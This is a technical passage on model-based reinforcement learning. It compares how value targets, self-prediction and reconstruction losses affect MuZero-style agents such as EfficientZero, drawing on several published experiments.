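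EfficientZero, the MuZero variant that did so well with two hours of play, makes three changes to MuZero. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced it and tested what happens without each of them:

1. It adds the consistency loss, which is a form of self-prediction.
2. The model predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately. It is often clear that a shot will hit, for example, but not on exactly which frame the points will arrive.
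3. For older data, the value target includes fewer of the old rewards before it switches to an estimate, and a new search with the current network supplies that estimate.

Without the consistency loss, EfficientZero did much worse in every game tested. Removing the small random alterations it makes to the screens before comparing them changed little as long as the consistency loss stayed, so the alterations are unlikely to explain the benefit. The test without the consistency loss kept MuZero's targets and search, so it is strong evidence that those targets alone are insufficient with 400,000 frames of experience.

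A reconstruction loss may add little when an agent has plenty of data from a single task. Hamrick and colleagues added one to MuZero in Minipacman, Sokoban and the three control tasks. Final scores barely changed, although early learning was faster in every task except Humanoid. The loss helped one of the weaker agents more, a variant that used search only to compute policy targets. In Acrobot, where rewards are sparse, that agent earned rewards only with the loss.

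Guei and colleagues found no clear trend when they varied the strength of the reconstruction and consistency losses in Go and Breakout. But their Go ratings were scattered between 919 and 1,131, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Together, the results suggest that next-state targets help most when data are scarce, levels vary or rewards are rare. He et al. had similarly expected richer targets to generalise better from little data, and value targets to be the most flexible because they don't directly constrain the hidden state.

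### Next-state targets in place of value targets

Adding a target shows what value targets lack. To find out what they contribute, one has to remove them. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-AC*, came closest to this. They compared three ways of training the model in otherwise similar agents:

- MuZero's value loss together with self-prediction
- the IterVAML loss together with self-prediction
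- self-prediction alone

IterVAML is the value-aware method whose loss is nearly the same as UCRL-VTR's regression. The self-prediction loss for one step is

$$\big\lVert g(h(o_t), a_t) - h(o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the encoder and $g$ is the transition model, as in MuZero. Training treats the second encoding as fixed, so the model has to move towards it. This makes it harder for the network to cheat by giving every observation the same encoding, which would reduce the loss to zero.

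The tasks were to make a simulated walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid run, with eight training runs for each setting. Adding a value loss to self-prediction clearly helped only with the humanoid, the hardest of the three. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss also helped on the two easier tasks, but no agent learned to make the humanoid run. These results agree with Farahmand's original argument that value-aware fitting is most useful when a model can't capture everything. When the network was large enough for the task, predicting the next encoding did about as well without a value loss.

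These agents chose continuous movements and improved their policies using gradients through the model, without tree search. The comparison therefore can't show how well MuZero would play Go or Atari games if trained on next-state targets alone. But it does cast doubt on whether value targets are generally the main reason MuZero-style agents perform well.

Voelcker and colleagues also removed the self-prediction loss on the walker task. The agent with MuZero's loss still learned, but the one with the IterVAML loss diverged. They suspect that MuZero's loss is more stable because its targets include real rewards, while IterVAML's target is another output of the value network. IterVAML's loss, the closest to value-targeted regression, therefore needed the self-prediction loss here, where a neural network had to learn the representation as well as the model. UCRL-VTR doesn't have this problem,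 because it works with known states and doesn't have to learn an encoding.

Yet every loss worked much better with a learned encoding than with a model that predicted the real state, even on the walker task. MuZero's hidden states, which have no counterpart in UCRL-VTR, are therefore probably another source of its strength.

When Voelcker and colleagues added random noise to the humanoid's movements, the agent with IterVAML performed better than the one with MuZero's loss. At the highest noise level, MuZero's loss gave no improvement over self-prediction alone. They attribute this to a bias in MuZero's loss, but their proof concerns stochastic models. The agents in the experiment appear to have used deterministic models, for which the same group's later calibration theory implies no such bias, so the cause of the drop remains unclear.

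### The 2020 guess about mixtures

Ayoub and colleagues guessed that mixing value targets with next-state targets would work better than value targets alone, but their own experiment in RiverSwim gave little support for this.

The experiments with neural networks support the guess much better. EfficientZero depends on its mixture when data are limited, and so did Voelcker and colleagues' later agents on the humanoid tasks. The mixtures also did best on new Procgen levels.

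Part of the disagreement may come from how the agents combine value targets with next-state targets. The optimistic agent in RiverSwim chose between two separate tabular models, which have no shared representation to improve. EfficientZero and the other neural agents train a single model on both targets at once, so next-state targets can improve the representation that the value predictions rely on.

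That agent also had a known reward function and optimism, which made its values informative early on. MuZero has neither, so next-state targets can help it more. But they can't replace exploration, because they train the model only on states the agent visits.
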